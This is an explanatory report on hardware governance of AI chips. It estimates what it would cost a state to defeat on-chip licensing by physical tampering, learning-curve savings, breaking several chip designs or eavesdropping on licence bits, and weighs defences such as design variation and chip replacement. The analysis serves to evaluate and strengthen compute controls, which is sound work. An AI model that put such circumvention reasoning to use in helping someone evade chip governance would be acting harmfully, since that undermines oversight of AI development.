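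With 10,000 security blocks, the attacker needs at least 10,000 cuts. Even at ten minutes each, they would take 208 working days per chip and cost $250,000, more than eight times the chip's price. Breakages would be worse still. If each cut had a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip undamaged, the chance that a chip survived all of them would be

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.005%

or about one chip in 22,000. Petrie adds that the features of an advanced chip are smaller than most common ion-beam machines can resolve, and that designers could place the security transistors right beside the essential ones. Against this design, Ansari's claim looks sound. Against a mechanism that depends on a single wire, it doesn't.

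Practice also lowers costs. In many industries, the cost of making a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total output doubles. If the cost of tampering fell by 15% with each doubling, and the first chip after the research phase cost $50,000, the 29,000th would cost about $4,500. A state with its own chip industry would also already have trained technicians, since chip makers find faults with the same tools used for tampering. The assembly lines that rebuilt graphics cards for data centres show that this kind of work can become routine, at least on circuit boards.

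Designers can try to prevent tampering from becoming routine. O'Gara and colleagues suggest embedding parts in materials that are difficult to work with, to make industrial modification more expensive. Variation between chips would also help, because a machine can repeat a cut automatically only if the target is always in the same place.

An operation with more than a hundred machines and several shifts of technicians would also be hard to keep secret, so it suits a state that has openly abandoned an agreement better than one that pretends to comply. A state cheating in secret might prefer a factory backdoor, which has no cost per chip.

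### Different designs

O'Gara and colleagues suggest making AI chips in many different designs, so that a successful attack on one design defeats only a fraction of the chips. Parts of a chip could use reconfigurable circuits, which the maker can arrange differently on each chip.

In the cost model, using several chip designs multiplies F. If there were four designs and each needed its own $50 million of research, an owner with 29,000 chips divided evenly among them would have to break all four to free every chip. This would raise the total cost from $195 million to $345 million, which is still much less than the price of the chips. An owner with 116,000 chips, also evenly divided, could break only one design and free the 29,000 chips that use it.

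Petrie would instead put several designs on the same chip, so an attacker would have to defeat all of them to free even one chip. Some blocks could use other signature methods, including ones that should resist quantum computers. Others could count the licences they have used instead of relying on a random number generator.

One type of block would use no cryptography. It would hold 10,000 secret bits, and the authority would have a copy. Each monthly licence would have to contain 50 of these bits, which the block selects at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper might know half of the 10,000 bits and so, on average, 25 of the 50 in the next licence. Guessing the rest would take about 2^25 attempts. With a one-second delay after each attempt, guessing one month's licence would take roughly a year.

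These blocks again rely on secrets shared between the chips and the authority. For a million chips with 1,000 of these blocks each, the authority's copy of the secrets would take up 1.25 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A thief who copied the drive could unlock all of these blocks, but chips that also contained blocks of the main type would stay locked.

More designs also mean more work for auditors and more chances of a mistake that stops a legitimate chip. Two rival accelerators could also contain the same flawed security component, because chip companies buy many standard circuits from outside suppliers.

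### Waiting for new chips

O'Gara and colleagues also see planned obsolescence as a defence. If companies replace their accelerators about every three years, and each new generation fixes the known flaws, attackers have to keep starting again. But they would still have their laboratories and experience, so F would probably be smaller the second time.

Replacement is also slow when the flaw is in the silicon. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding governance hardware to all leading chip designs might take one to four years, and a repair would face similar delays. Older chips remain useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so flawed chips could be used there for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. An owner of 29,000 freed H100s could complete 13 training runs of 10^26 operations in 3.7 years, at 100 days per run.

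The freed chips would meanwhile become a smaller part of the world's computing power. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, a chip generation that provided all of that computing power when its sales ended would provide about 8% of it three years later. This decline matters if the regulator wants to stop a rival from overtaking everyone else, but it matters less if the regulator wants to prevent anyone from building a particular dangerous system, because the old chips can do as much work as before. Ansari cites research showing that developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of performance, so the same 29,000 chips could produce more capable models as they age.
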